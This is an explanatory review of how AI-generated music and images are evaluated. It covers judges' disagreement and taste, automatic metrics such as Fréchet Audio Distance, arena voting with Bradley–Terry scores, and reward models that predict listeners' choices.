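Hopkins and colleagues attribute the difference to what the evaluators were looking at. In advertising images, the share of comments mentioning typography rose from 3 per cent at ideation to about 34 per cent at refinement, and evaluators can agree fairly easily that lettering is illegible. Landing pages showed the opposite trend because all four models produced acceptable pages by the end, with average ratings between about 3.9 and 4.4. With no obvious failures left to penalise, evaluators increasingly justified their choices by personal preference.

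This is plausible, but the figures are less impressive than they look. If each W comes from a panel of five, the average correlation between two evaluators rose from 0.18 to 0.44 for advertising images. For landing pages it fell from 0.36 to 0.12 and then rose to 0.17, so in the last two stages those evaluators agreed not much more than they would have by chance.

### Does the benchmark separate standards from taste?

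The paper's main claim is that judges agree on criteria that can be checked and disagree on matters of taste. It reports that agreement was consistently higher for prompt adherence than for visual appeal, but its tables don't give agreement for each criterion separately. They do show that average scores can differ by criterion. At the refinement stage, for example, two image models scored 4.00 and 4.03 for prompt adherence but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal. These averages are evidence that evaluators distinguished the two criteria, but they don't show whether evaluators agreed more about one than the other.

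Ratings of usability and visual appeal were also strongly correlated at refinement (0.82), which is surprising if usability mainly reflects professional standards and visual appeal mainly reflects taste. Many evaluators may have formed a general impression of each output and let it influence both ratings.

The table of alphas is the hardest to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. It has 60 values, one for each model at each stage in each area. Twelve are negative, another ten are below 0.1, and only one exceeds 0.667, a common minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. The four alphas for landing pages at the ideation stage, where W was a moderate 0.484, range from −0.06 to 0.08.

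These results are compatible because W measures whether evaluators agree about which model is better, while each alpha measures whether they agree about which of one model's outputs are better. Professionals could agree that Claude's pages are better than Qwen's without agreeing on which of Claude's pages is best. A single model's outputs may also be so similar in quality that evaluators can't reliably tell them apart, which lowers alpha even if their tastes don't differ. In six of the 15 combinations of area and stage, the paper's test found no significant difference between the four models' ratings.

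Low alphas therefore don't show that professionals have different tastes, because careless rating and very similar outputs would lower them too. The written comments support Hopkins and colleagues' interpretation better than the statistics do. One evaluator called an image "editorial and stylish" and another thought it looked cheap, which sounds like a real difference in taste.

The released file of paired choices has 3,174 records, well short of the 5,940 given in the text. According to the paper, no model led all three stages in any area, but its table of win rates has Gemini 3 Image leading all three for brand images. A chart of head-to-head results instead puts GPT Image 1.5 ahead at ideation. The authors acknowledge that the small panel limits the statistical significance of the results. All five authors work for the company that supplied the evaluators, and it stands to gain if AI developers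 decide that they need professionals' taste. This is a reason to check the public data and to repeat the study with a larger panel recruited elsewhere.

### Do these two songs sound similar?

Judges may also disagree because the question is vague. MIREX, an annual contest for music software, used to have programs choose songs to match a given song, then ask people how similar each pair sounded. In 2006, three people graded each pair from 0 to 10. *On inter-rater agreement in audio music similarity* (Flexer, 2014) found correlations of only 0.37 to 0.43 between graders. When one grader gave a pair 9 or more, the other two gave it 6.54 on average.

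Flexer treats 6.54 as an upper limit on the average score a program could earn, since other people will give a lower score to a pair that one person finds almost perfectly matched. The best program of 2009 scored 6.46, and none did better in the following years. *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity* (Flexer and Grill, 2016) makes the same argument but warns that the 2009 result may have been lucky, because the program's pooled average from 2009 to 2014 was about 0.9 points lower on the same scale.

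The figure of 6.54 is better understood as an estimate for this question and this kind of song than as a fixed limit. Graders would presumably all give a very high score to two nearly identical recordings, but the contest excluded songs by the same artist, which removed many of the easiest matches. Disagreement similarly limits reward models and complicates judgements about whether one song copies another.

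Flexer and Grill recommend more specific questions, because "sounding similar" could refer to melody, tempo, mood, instruments or lyrics. The 2006 contest offers some support: agreement was 0.37 in a separate task about melodies and 0.21 for general similarity, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for judgements in categories. The two tasks also used different material, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

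Another option is to choose more similar listeners. For *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation*, Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021) recruited people of similar age and musical background and tested them twice, two weeks apart. The listeners agreed with their own earlier answers more than with each other. Agreement was lower when all the songs came from one genre, probably because listeners could no longer tell the songs apart by genre. A benchmark that asks for ten versions of a bossa nova would have the same problem.

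### Shared and private taste

Psychologists can work out how much of a disagreement is due to taste. If a listener gives a bossa nova clip five out of five, it may be because most people like the clip or because she scores everything highly. She may also like this clip more than other people do, even after allowing for her generous scoring. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes the corresponding division of the variance into parts due to the item, the participant, and the interaction between them. The item's part is shared taste, and the interaction is private taste.

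When each person rates a work only once, private taste can't be separated from noise. A second rating from the same person a week later shows how much of their difference from other raters persists. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this outside art. When people rated the gender of unfamiliar faces twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87, and ratings from different people correlated at 0.79. For how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Dividing the correlation between people by the correlation between one person's two sets of ratings gives a rough estimate of how much of the stable variation is shared, about 91 per cent for gender and 60 per cent for dominance.

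Much of people's taste in singing also seems to be personal. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recorded 22 trained singers performing the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words to an adult and to an infant. The 62 listeners who rated how much they liked each recording had widely different preferences in every style. The singers they liked most on average were also only partly the same from one style to another.

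Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Bruder and colleagues recalculated some earlier results for pictures as the correlation between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for buildings and 0.31 for artworks. One explanation is that faces and landscapes matter to everyone in similar ways, whereas art leaves more room for individual associations. This explanation fit singing less well. The team expected the most agreement about lullabies, which are found all over the world, and the least about opera, but people agreed about opera roughly as much as about lullabies, and they agreed least about pop.

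People also seem to know less about what others like in abstract art than in faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, half the participants rated how much they liked each picture, and the other half how much others would like it. Thinking about other people's taste made less difference for abstract art than for faces, which fits the view that people have no well-known standard for judging abstract art.

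In all these studies of art and voices, participants judged how much they liked something or how attractive it was. People may well agree more about aesthetic quality than about what they like. If so, and if critics can set their own likes aside, the studies overstate how much critics disagree about quality.

### Experts and novices

Experts also disagree with one another. The paper on bel canto evaluation cites a study of 61 conservatoire recitals in which the marks of three experienced external evaluators had an average correlation of 0.50, so each one's marks accounted for about a quarter of the variance in another's. The paper's own four evaluators had a single-judge reliability of 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.20 to 0.59. These figures are little or no higher than the 0.40 for ordinary people judging the beauty of pictures. The comparison is loose, because a standard set of pictures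 may vary in appeal far more than trained singers vary in ability.

Expertise can still change the result by changing what people prefer. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* reports that the two groups like different levels of harmonic complexity, and cites earlier research in which musical training affected how much complexity people like in music. A panel of jazz musicians might therefore prefer a bossa nova with dense chords that other listeners find fussy. Both groups could be consistent in their judgements, so the organiser would have to decide which group the benchmark should represent.

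Differences between judges don't always affect the ranking. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, had 255 people rate four kinds of drawing, made by artists, non-artists and an image model. People who described themselves as more responsive to art gave higher scores to everything, but they ranked the four kinds in nearly the same order as less responsive people did. This comparison was of responsiveness, not expertise, and the two groups could still have disagreed about individual drawings. Agreement on the order might nonetheless be enough for a benchmark that only compares systems.

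It is hard to say whether experts' tastes are more alike than other people's. *Warm, lively, rough?* compared art history students with psychology students, who knew far less about art. The researchers estimated the private share of each group's judgements but could not reliably calculate margins of error for these estimates, so they described the differences between the groups without testing them.

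### Telling taste from error

One reason to treat disagreement as noise is that people are not consistent with themselves. When people rated twice how dominant a face looked, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.62, so some of their disagreement with each other must also have been noise. Flexer and colleagues found that people's mood during the test affected how consistent they were, and an organiser has little reason to preserve that effect. Average ratings can also be stable across countries even when individuals disagree. In an earlier study of pop singing by Bruder's group, individual listeners agreed little (alpha was 0.16), but the average ratings from German and American listeners were highly correlated. A company that can release only one version of a model may reasonably want to know which version most people prefer.

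Averaging judges' scores can put work that is nobody's favourite in first place. Suppose half the listeners rate a simple piece of music 9 out of 10, a moderately complex one 7 and a complex one 2, while the other half rate them 2, 7 and 9. The moderately complex piece wins with an average of 7, against 5.5 for each of the others. Training a model on these averages would push it towards moderately complex pieces and away from the music that each group likes best.

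Researchers have often found that people like moderately complex art and music best, so a graph of liking against complexity forms an upside-down U. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 people computer-generated images and found that this curve came from combining groups with different preferences. One group liked images less as they became more complex. In *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, Güçlütürk and van Lier (2019) clustered listeners by their ratings of song excerpts and found that complexity strongly influenced their preferences.

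People who like the same genre can still differ in taste, so having a separate panel for each genre may not prevent disagreement. Siebrasse and Wald-Fuhrmann (2023), in *You don’t know a person(’s taste) when you only know which genre*, surveyed 2,086 people in Germany and found four to six classes of taste among fans of the same genre. Some classes differed in how much they liked the genre's easier, mainstream styles compared with its harder or more sophisticated ones.

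The simplest test to help an organiser tell taste from error is to play each judge some of the clips again after a week or two. If a judge gives the same unusual scores again, they are probably not random. They could still be errors, because a listener with poor headphones will miss the same bass line twice. Retesting can also make real taste look like noise, since some people enjoy sad songs more on some days than on others.

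Stable camps of judges are stronger evidence of differing tastes, provided that the organiser tests them on new material. Clustering software will find groups in almost any set of ratings, so she should form the camps with one set of clips and check whether the same people divide the same way over another. Differences between individuals' favourites are much weaker evidence. In *Keypress-Based Musical Preference Is Both Individual and Lawful*, at least 83 per cent of listeners had an order of preference for classical music that nobody else shared, and 70 per cent did for popular music. But even eight items can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so people with very similar tastes will rarely match exactly.

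The third kind of evidence is the reasons judges give. If an evaluator marks down an advertisement because its text is illegible, other people can check, but if she says it lacks life, they may disagree without either side having missed anything. Reasons are imperfect evidence because people don't always know why they like something, but they can show that two judges were answering different questions. Hopkins and colleagues collected thousands of written responses but report no repeat ratings by the same evaluators, so they can't say how much of the disagreement would have lasted if those evaluators had rated the work again.

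A pilot study, *Can We Increase Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Modeling General Music Similarity?* (2019), combined a retest after two weeks with interviews. Listeners were more consistent with themselves than with each other, and the interviews suggested that many had relied on genre to decide whether songs were similar. An organiser of a similar evaluation can ask about genre separately and see how much disagreement remains.

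## Automatic scores that compare generated music with existing music

Listening tests take time and money, and a developer who trains a new version of a model every few days can't run one for each version. Developers therefore also use metrics computed without listeners. The most common is Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which measures how closely a collection of generated clips resembles a collection of existing music. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (2026) calls it a standard measure of fidelity and diversity, and recent papers on new systems, such as *AudioGAR* (2026), still report it.

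### How Fréchet Audio Distance works

*Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) proposed the metric of the same name for music enhancement, making a poor recording sound more like a studio one. The metric adapts the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is used for generated images.

The calculation starts by turning both collections into embeddings. Kilgour and colleagues used VGGish, a neural network trained to classify YouTube videos by their sound. It turns each one-second window of audio into an embedding of 128 numbers. The windows overlap by half, so a ten-second clip yields 19 embeddings.

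The next step is to fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each collection's embeddings. Two quantities define the curve. The mean, μ, is the centre of the collection. The covariance, Σ, records how much each of the 128 numbers varies and which of them vary together. FAD is the squared distance between the two means plus a term for the difference between the covariances:

FAD = ‖μg − μr‖² + tr(Σg + Σr − 2(ΣgΣr)^½)

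Here g stands for the generated music, r for the reference set, and tr (the trace) for the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better.

The formula is easier to follow if each embedding is a single number. The covariance is then the square of the standard deviation, s, and the trace term becomes sg² + sr² − 2sgsr, which equals (sg − sr)². With m for the mean, this gives:

FAD = (mg − mr)² + (sg − sr)²

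Suppose the reference set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Generated collection | Mean | Standard deviation | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference set | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coherent new style, two units away | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One perfectly average clip, repeated | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the clips at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### What the score rewards

The exact copy gets 0, a perfect score, although it contains no new music. The new style gets 4 however good it is, which is worse than the score for repeating one average clip. FAD therefore gives better scores to music that resembles the reference set. An organiser could fill that set with adventurous music, but couldn't include a style that nobody has recorded yet.

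The penalty for novelty also depends on the embedding. VGGish was trained to distinguish kinds of sound, so a bossa nova with strange harmonies but ordinary guitar and drums might score almost as well as a conventional one. A new timbre would probably worsen the score more than strange harmonies would.

FAD in its usual form can't rate a single clip either, because it compares whole collections. A developer who gets a poor score for 500 clips doesn't know which ones caused it. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) calculated a separate FAD for each song and found it useful for spotting outliers and predicting perceived quality. But a good song doesn't need to vary as much as a whole collection. In the one-number example, a consistent song with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would score 0.64, while a song that moved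 through every style in the reference set could score 0.

The original method also doesn't measure the order of events. Kilgour and colleagues acknowledge that one-second windows miss long-range changes within a song. The means and covariances of the embeddings don't depend on their order, so cutting a song into short pieces and shuffling them would change the FAD only slightly, because of the joins.

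Small collections also inflate FAD. Even a perfect system's clips would differ slightly from the reference set by chance, and because FAD squares the difference between the means, these differences add to the score instead of cancelling out. For embeddings of 128 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, chance variation in the mean alone adds about 128/n to the score, where n is the number of independent embeddings. That is 1.28 for 100 embeddings and 0.03 for 5,000. Kilgour and colleagues found that 100 five-second clips were too few for a stable score, that about 300 gave usable results, and that 5,000, or roughly seven hours of audio, would be ideal. Gui and colleagues reduce the bias by calculating FAD at several collection sizes and extrapolating to an infinite collection.

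### Kernel Audio Distance and MAUVE Audio Divergence

Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025), in *KAD*, proposed Kernel Audio Distance to remove both the small-sample bias and the assumption that embeddings follow a bell curve. It compares embeddings in pairs, using a similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The setting σ controls how quickly similarity falls, and Chung and colleagues set it to the median distance between embeddings in the reference set. The score, which they multiply by 1,000 for convenience, is:

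average similarity within the generated set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

This fixes the last case in the table. Clips split between −1 and +1 have the same mean and standard deviation as the reference set, so FAD can't distinguish them from a bell curve, but their pairwise similarities differ. A perfect system's score also averages 0 for any number of clips, although a single result can be too high or slightly negative. Large departures affect this score less than they affect FAD. If all the reference clips sat at one point and all the generated clips at another, with σ at 1, moving the points from two units apart to ten would raise the score before scaling from 1.73 to almost exactly 2, while FAD would rise from 4 to 100.

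*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAUVE Audio Divergence, or MAD. Its embeddings come from MERT, a network trained on music recordings without human labels. A program sorts the embeddings into clusters and compares the share of each collection in each cluster. If a tenth of the reference music were in a cluster of solo guitar pieces and none of the generated music were, the score would get worse.

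Both metrics describe a collection in more detail than FAD does, but a copy of the reference set still gets the best score. *InvFlowFD* (2026) replaces the reference set with a music-generating model to assess quality. That model was trained on existing music, so its scores may well favour music that resembles it too.

### Scores for content and for the prompt

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares what a classifier detects in generated and reference music. Suppose the classifier gives a reference clip probabilities of 0.8 for guitar and 0.2 for piano, and a generated clip 0.5 for each. The divergence is the sum, over the labels, of the reference probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

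0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

Identical probabilities give 0. The metric can show that a bossa nova has the expected instruments, but not how good the music is.

The CLAP score measures how well a generated clip matches its text prompt. Unlike FAD, it needs no reference recordings and works for a single clip. CLAP is a network trained on audio paired with written descriptions, so that matching text and sound lie close together in its embedding space. The score is the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the clip's, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

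General versions of CLAP are not specialized for music, and Kader and Karmaker list alternatives, such as MuQ-MuLan and CLaMP 3, that perform better because they were trained on larger or more musical datasets. A high score also doesn't prove that the system followed the prompt. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wang points out that a requested attribute may appear only because the model produces it often. For example, a system that nearly always produces guitar music will score well on prompts for guitar.

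### How FAD performed with listeners

FAD gained its reputation from a test in which Kilgour and colleagues applied distortions such as noise, pops and speed changes to 300 five-second clips, using 21 settings in all. Twenty raters made 69,300 comparisons between versions of the same clip, choosing the one that sounded most like a studio recording. FAD's correlation with their judgements was 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion ratio, an older metric that needs the original recording. That is a respectable result for audio fidelity, but the raters never judged whether one piece of music was better than another.

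*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on generated music. The researchers gave 12 models the same 500 sets of three tags and collected 6,000 ten-second instrumental clips. For 100 of the tag sets, they paired every model's clip with every other model's and with a human-made track from the MTG-Jamendo collection. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 choices, half about which clip they preferred and half about which fitted the tags better.

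The team calculated FAD with five embedding models, using MTG-Jamendo as the reference set. Their published scores give the following rank correlations with listeners' preferences, where 1 means that the metric and the listeners put the models in the same order:

| Embedding used for FAD | All 12 models | Without the Suno and Udio models |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, trained on music and general audio | 0.85 | 0.69 |
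| CLAP, general audio version | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| PANNs, a sound classifier | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| EnCodec, a network for compressing audio | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| VGGish | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The choice of embedding matters. With VGGish, the usual embedding, FAD ranked the listeners' favourite, Suno v3.5, seventh. With PANNs, it correctly placed the three Suno and Udio models at the top, but its ranking of the other nine was unrelated to listeners' preferences. All these correlations are uncertain because they rest on so few models. They also measure only how well a metric ranks systems, not whether it can pick the better of two clips.

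Listeners also preferred both Suno models and Udio to the MTG-Jamendo tracks. If a metric's best score, 0, means matching the reference set, a system that improves on the reference music can only score worse. FAD may have been more useful when generated music was plainly worse than real music and becoming more like it usually meant getting better.

Scores from the versions of CLAP trained on music best matched listeners' judgments of prompt adherence. This supports using the CLAP score as intended, to measure how well music fits its prompt, at least for prompts made of three common tags.

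### The test of MAUVE Audio Divergence

Huang and colleagues began with artificial tests. For each one, they made 11 collections of music, each worse than the last, and checked whether a metric ranked them in the right order. One test added noise, and another disturbed the timing and pitch of notes. A third made a generator work from shorter and shorter stretches of its own music, which produced jarring transitions. The fourth reduced variety by using fewer prompts.

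Kendall's tau measures agreement as the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. MAD had an average tau of 0.84, and FAD with VGGish had 0.49. FAD was particularly weak on the wrong notes and rhythms. Its average tau over several embeddings was 0.91 for noise but only 0.44 for musicality, and the musicality result varied greatly between embeddings.

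The team then collected the MusicPrefs judgements. Crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of clips from seven open models, 120 for each of the 21 pairs of models. They chose the better clip for fidelity and for musicality without seeing the prompt, and Huang and colleagues pooled the two sets of choices. MAD ordered 17 of the 21 pairs of models as listeners did (tau = 0.62). FAD matched listeners on 12 pairs (tau = 0.14), which is only slightly better than guessing.

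MAD's result is promising, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the correlation as statistically significant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. All four of MAD's mistakes involved one model, Stable Audio Open, which it ranked first and listeners ranked fifth. However, Huang and colleagues chose the metric using the artificial tests before testing it against human judgements, so they did not tune it to the listeners' answers.

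FAD with CLAP embeddings also got only 12 of the 21 pairs right, although CLAP was the best choice in Grötschla and colleagues' test. The studies used different models, prompts and reference sets, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Huang and colleagues' models may have been too similar for this metric, since six of the seven scores fell between 3.88 and 3.99. A good correlation in one study is therefore weak evidence that the same metric will work on another group of systems.

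The reference set can change results too. MusicCaps, a popular choice, includes some recordings whose captions describe them as low quality, and Huang and colleagues note that using it can make FAD agree poorly with listeners. They mainly used 4,230 popular songs from the Free Music Archive. When they repeated the artificial tests with a private set of 7,846 licensed songs, FAD's average fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, but the average for another metric, density, rose from 0.29 to 0.55.

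### Metrics that disagree with each other

*From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared five music systems using MAD, Kernel Audio Distance and a model trained on human ratings. No listeners rated the systems, so the study shows whether the metrics agree, but not which is right. MusicGen-Large was closest to the MusicCaps recordings by MAD, while JASCO was closest by Kernel Audio Distance. YuE, which sings lyrics, was especially far from them by Kernel Audio Distance but came second for predicted enjoyment.

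YuE's result may reflect the choice of comparison music more than the quality of its own. It generated clips of about 50 seconds from a set of 50 lyrics, while the MusicCaps recordings last ten seconds. A system for full songs could produce excellent music that still measures as far from a collection of short clips.

Recent tests on other kinds of audio have not settled which distance is best. Chung and colleagues found that Kernel Audio Distance agreed with listeners better than FAD did for sound effects. *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (2026) used the same data and found that Kernel Audio Distance's agreement with listeners fell sharply when the comparison moved from nine whole systems to 63 combinations of system and sound category. With EnCodec embeddings, no metric had a correlation with listeners' ratings above 0.07. *Towards Evaluating Generative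 Audio* (2025), by Modrzejewski and colleagues, used embeddings from audio codecs and reported that FAD agreed with listening tests better than the kernel distance did.

They also cite *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) for the finding that an embedding model's training task affects which properties of sound FAD can detect. This may explain some of the conflict, since training a network to compress audio does little to make it represent what makes a melody good. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana et al. found similar problems with FID, the image metric that inspired FAD. It contradicted human raters and gave inconsistent results when the number of images changed.

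### Why developers still use these scores

Automatic scores are repeatable and don't require recruiting listeners. Grötschla and colleagues needed thousands of people to rank 12 models, and adding a thirteenth would mean recruiting more. A developer can calculate FAD for a new model without them, and another laboratory using the same clips, embedding model and reference set should get the same number. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend that papers name the embedding model and reference set and give the number of clips, because scores aren't comparable without this information.

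The scores are also good at detecting gross failures. In Huang and colleagues' noise test, even the weakest metric ranked most pairs of collections correctly. If a change to a model doubles its FAD while everything else stays the same, a developer has good reason to listen for a fault before paying for a panel.

Collection-level scores can also reveal a lack of variety that listeners may miss. Someone who hears one pleasant bossa nova can't tell that the system produces almost the same piece for every prompt. Low variety reduces the spread of the embeddings, which usually raises FAD. FAD is far from a perfect detector, with an average of 0.61 in the variety test, but a listening test that plays people one or two clips per system can hardly detect the problem.

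During development, a small improvement in FAD is best treated as a reason to listen to more clips. It is weaker evidence of better music if the developer has trained the model to improve the score. One example is DRAGON, a music generator optimised using 20 automatic metrics and a model of human preferences. Its scores improved on several metrics, including FAD, but Zhang and colleagues consider it debatable whether such gains match what people prefer.

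## Preference votes, rankings and models that predict them

The direct way to find out which of two tracks people prefer is to play them both and ask. Choosing is easier than rating, because a listener doesn't have to decide what 4 out of 5 means and then stick to it. Websites called arenas collect these choices and turn them into rankings of music systems. Researchers also use such choices to train reward models, which predict what listeners would choose. Developers can then train music generators to produce tracks that the reward models score highly.

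### Two music arenas

A visitor to Music Arena writes a prompt, such as "a melancholy bossa nova". A language model rejects prompts that are offensive or refer to copyrighted music, and checks whether the request implies singing, so that only suitable systems receive it. Two systems then each generate a track. The site delivers both tracks at once and hides the systems' names and the tracks' lengths. After playing at least four seconds of each, the visitor can vote for either track, declare a tie, or vote that both are bad.

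After voting, a Music Arena user learns which systems made the tracks and can download the one she preferred. The developers describe the download as an incentive to cast a decisive vote, so some people may pick a winner when they hear no real difference. Voters ask for music they want, which is an advantage over most listening tests, but the developers expect them to be disproportionately American and enthusiastic about AI.

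Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a more controlled arena. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the public can vote, but only the votes of a vetted private panel count towards the rankings. Most prompts come from a fixed set, and staff review any that users submit. The tracks last about three minutes if the system allows it, and the company adjusts them to a similar loudness so that a track can't win by being louder. Panellists must hear at least ten seconds of each track. Instrumental and vocal music have separate rankings, with further rankings by genre.

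Neither minimum is long enough to judge how a song develops, and people often decide quickly. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators for its dataset of such choices played clips for a median of 13.5 seconds, although the median clip lasted 30 seconds.

### From votes to scores

Artificial Analysis turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, and Music Arena's developers planned a similar ranking. The model gives each system a single number, R, and assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. On the scale that chess players know as Elo, the formula is:

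chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. With only two systems, the answer is simple:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)

If A wins 60 votes and B wins 40, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. The model can also compare systems that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, A should be about 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69 per cent of the time.

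Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every system would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1,100 in one arena can't be compared with 1,100 in another. Measuring a small gap reliably also takes many votes. If A wins 60 of 100 votes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 50 to 70 per cent, so the true gap could be from 3 to 144 points.

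### What the ranking leaves out

A 60 to 40 split can arise in very different ways. Suppose that system A makes dense arrangements and system B makes sparse ones:

| 100 listeners | Votes for A | Gap in scores | Chance that a listener votes the same way twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60 per cent of the time | 60 | 70 points | 52 per cent |
| 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B | 60 | 70 points | 100 per cent |

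A developer who offers only A loses little in the first case, but in the second gives 40 people music they consistently like less. Both cases produce the same ranking, though the ranking in the second would reverse if the arena happened to attract 40 fans of dense arrangements and 60 of sparse ones.

The Bradley–Terry model also can't represent circular preferences. If a third of listeners rank three systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The three systems would get equal scores, and the model would predict a 50% chance of either system winning in every pair.

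An arena can recover some of this information. Genre rankings would separate the two audiences if they preferred different genres, but earlier studies found that fans of the same genre also differ in taste. Music Arena stores an anonymous identifier with each vote, so researchers can link one person's votes and check whether that person keeps choosing the same kind of music. The "both bad" votes are also useful because a system can lead a ranking just by being the least bad.

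### How a reward model learns from choices

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on choices between clips. They used two existing networks, CLAP and MERT, without changing them, to turn each clip and its prompt into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a much smaller network to turn those numbers into a single score.

To learn from a choice, TuneJury scores both clips and converts the difference into a probability:

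chance that clip A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, with a score for each clip instead of each system. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, A's chance of winning is 69 per cent. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the listener's choice, so it is 0.37 if she chose A and 1.17 if she chose B. Training adjusts the small network to reduce the average penalty. For a tie, the target is a probability of one half.

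Of the 17,554 training pairs, 12,480 came from the study in which Grötschla and colleagues compared 12 music models. The rest came from MusicPrefs, Music Arena and SongEval. SongEval contains ratings rather than choices between songs, so Kim and colleagues paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point and counted the higher-rated song as the preferred one.

TuneJury picked the winner in 70.9 per cent of 2,035 pairs that were not in its training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 249 SongEval pairs, which Kim and colleagues had selected for their clear differences, raised this figure slightly. TuneJury was right on 90.8 per cent of them and about 68 per cent of the rest. Only 20 of the test pairs came from Music Arena.

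TuneJury's predictions were more reliable when the gap between two scores was larger. It did no better than chance when the scores were less than 0.13 apart, but it was right 97 per cent of the time when they differed by more than 2.64. It also ranked whole systems far better than it chose between clips, because averaging partly cancels out the errors on single clips. Its average scores ranked the systems in Grötschla and colleagues' study in nearly the same order as listeners did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, though it had trained on other votes from that study.

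### Models that learn from ratings

Some scorers predict ratings instead of choices. The SongEval model learned from the musicians' ratings of full songs in the SongEval dataset. Meta's Audiobox-Aesthetics gives any audio clip four scores: production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. Kim and colleagues prefer to train on choices because people use rating scales differently, and one person's use of a scale can change over time.

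Ma and colleagues' benchmark, CMI-RewardBench, compares these approaches. CMI stands for "compositional multimodal instruction", a request that may combine a description with lyrics or a reference recording. For their dataset, CMI-Pref, 31 annotators compared 4,027 pairs of clips from 23 systems. In each pair, they chose the more musical clip and the one that better fitted the request, and rated their confidence in each choice. The benchmark uses 500 of these pairs, 1,340 votes from Music Arena, and two sets of rated clips.

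| Scorer | What it learned from | Correct on Music Arena votes | Correct on CMI-Pref musicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' model | AI-generated labels, then human choices and ratings | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| SongEval model | Musicians' ratings | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| TuneJury | Mostly human choices | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics, production quality | Human ratings | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No specific training for this task | 68.9% | 65.8% |

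The top three models score too close together on the Music Arena votes to rank with confidence, so this comparison doesn't show that choices make better training data than ratings. Ma and colleagues' model leads on CMI-Pref partly because it was trained on other pairs from the same dataset.

Including the request helped a model predict even musicality, which annotators were supposed to judge separately. The version of Ma and colleagues' model that was given the request was right 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for the version without it. Most of the improvement came from requests with a reference recording. Ma and colleagues suggest that a request for a lo-fi sound may lead annotators to hear poor fidelity as a musical choice. A model may also use the request to predict what could go wrong in a clip.

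### How accurate could a predictor be?

A score of 78 per cent is slightly above the rate of human agreement. When annotators labelled the 500 CMI-Pref test pairs again, their labels matched the original ones 75.2 per cent of the time for musicality and 75.0 per cent for fit to the request.

If these figures compare one person's vote with another's, they imply a limit on how well any program can predict votes. Suppose that in every pair 85.5 per cent of annotators would prefer the same clip. Two annotators chosen at random would then agree with probability 0.855² + 0.145², or about 75 per cent. A program that always picked the majority's favourite would match one annotator's vote 85.5 per cent of the time, and no program could do better without data on who was voting.

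The limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. If half the pairs had an obvious winner and the other half were coin tosses, annotators would still agree 75 per cent of the time, but the best possible program would be right only 75 per cent of the time.

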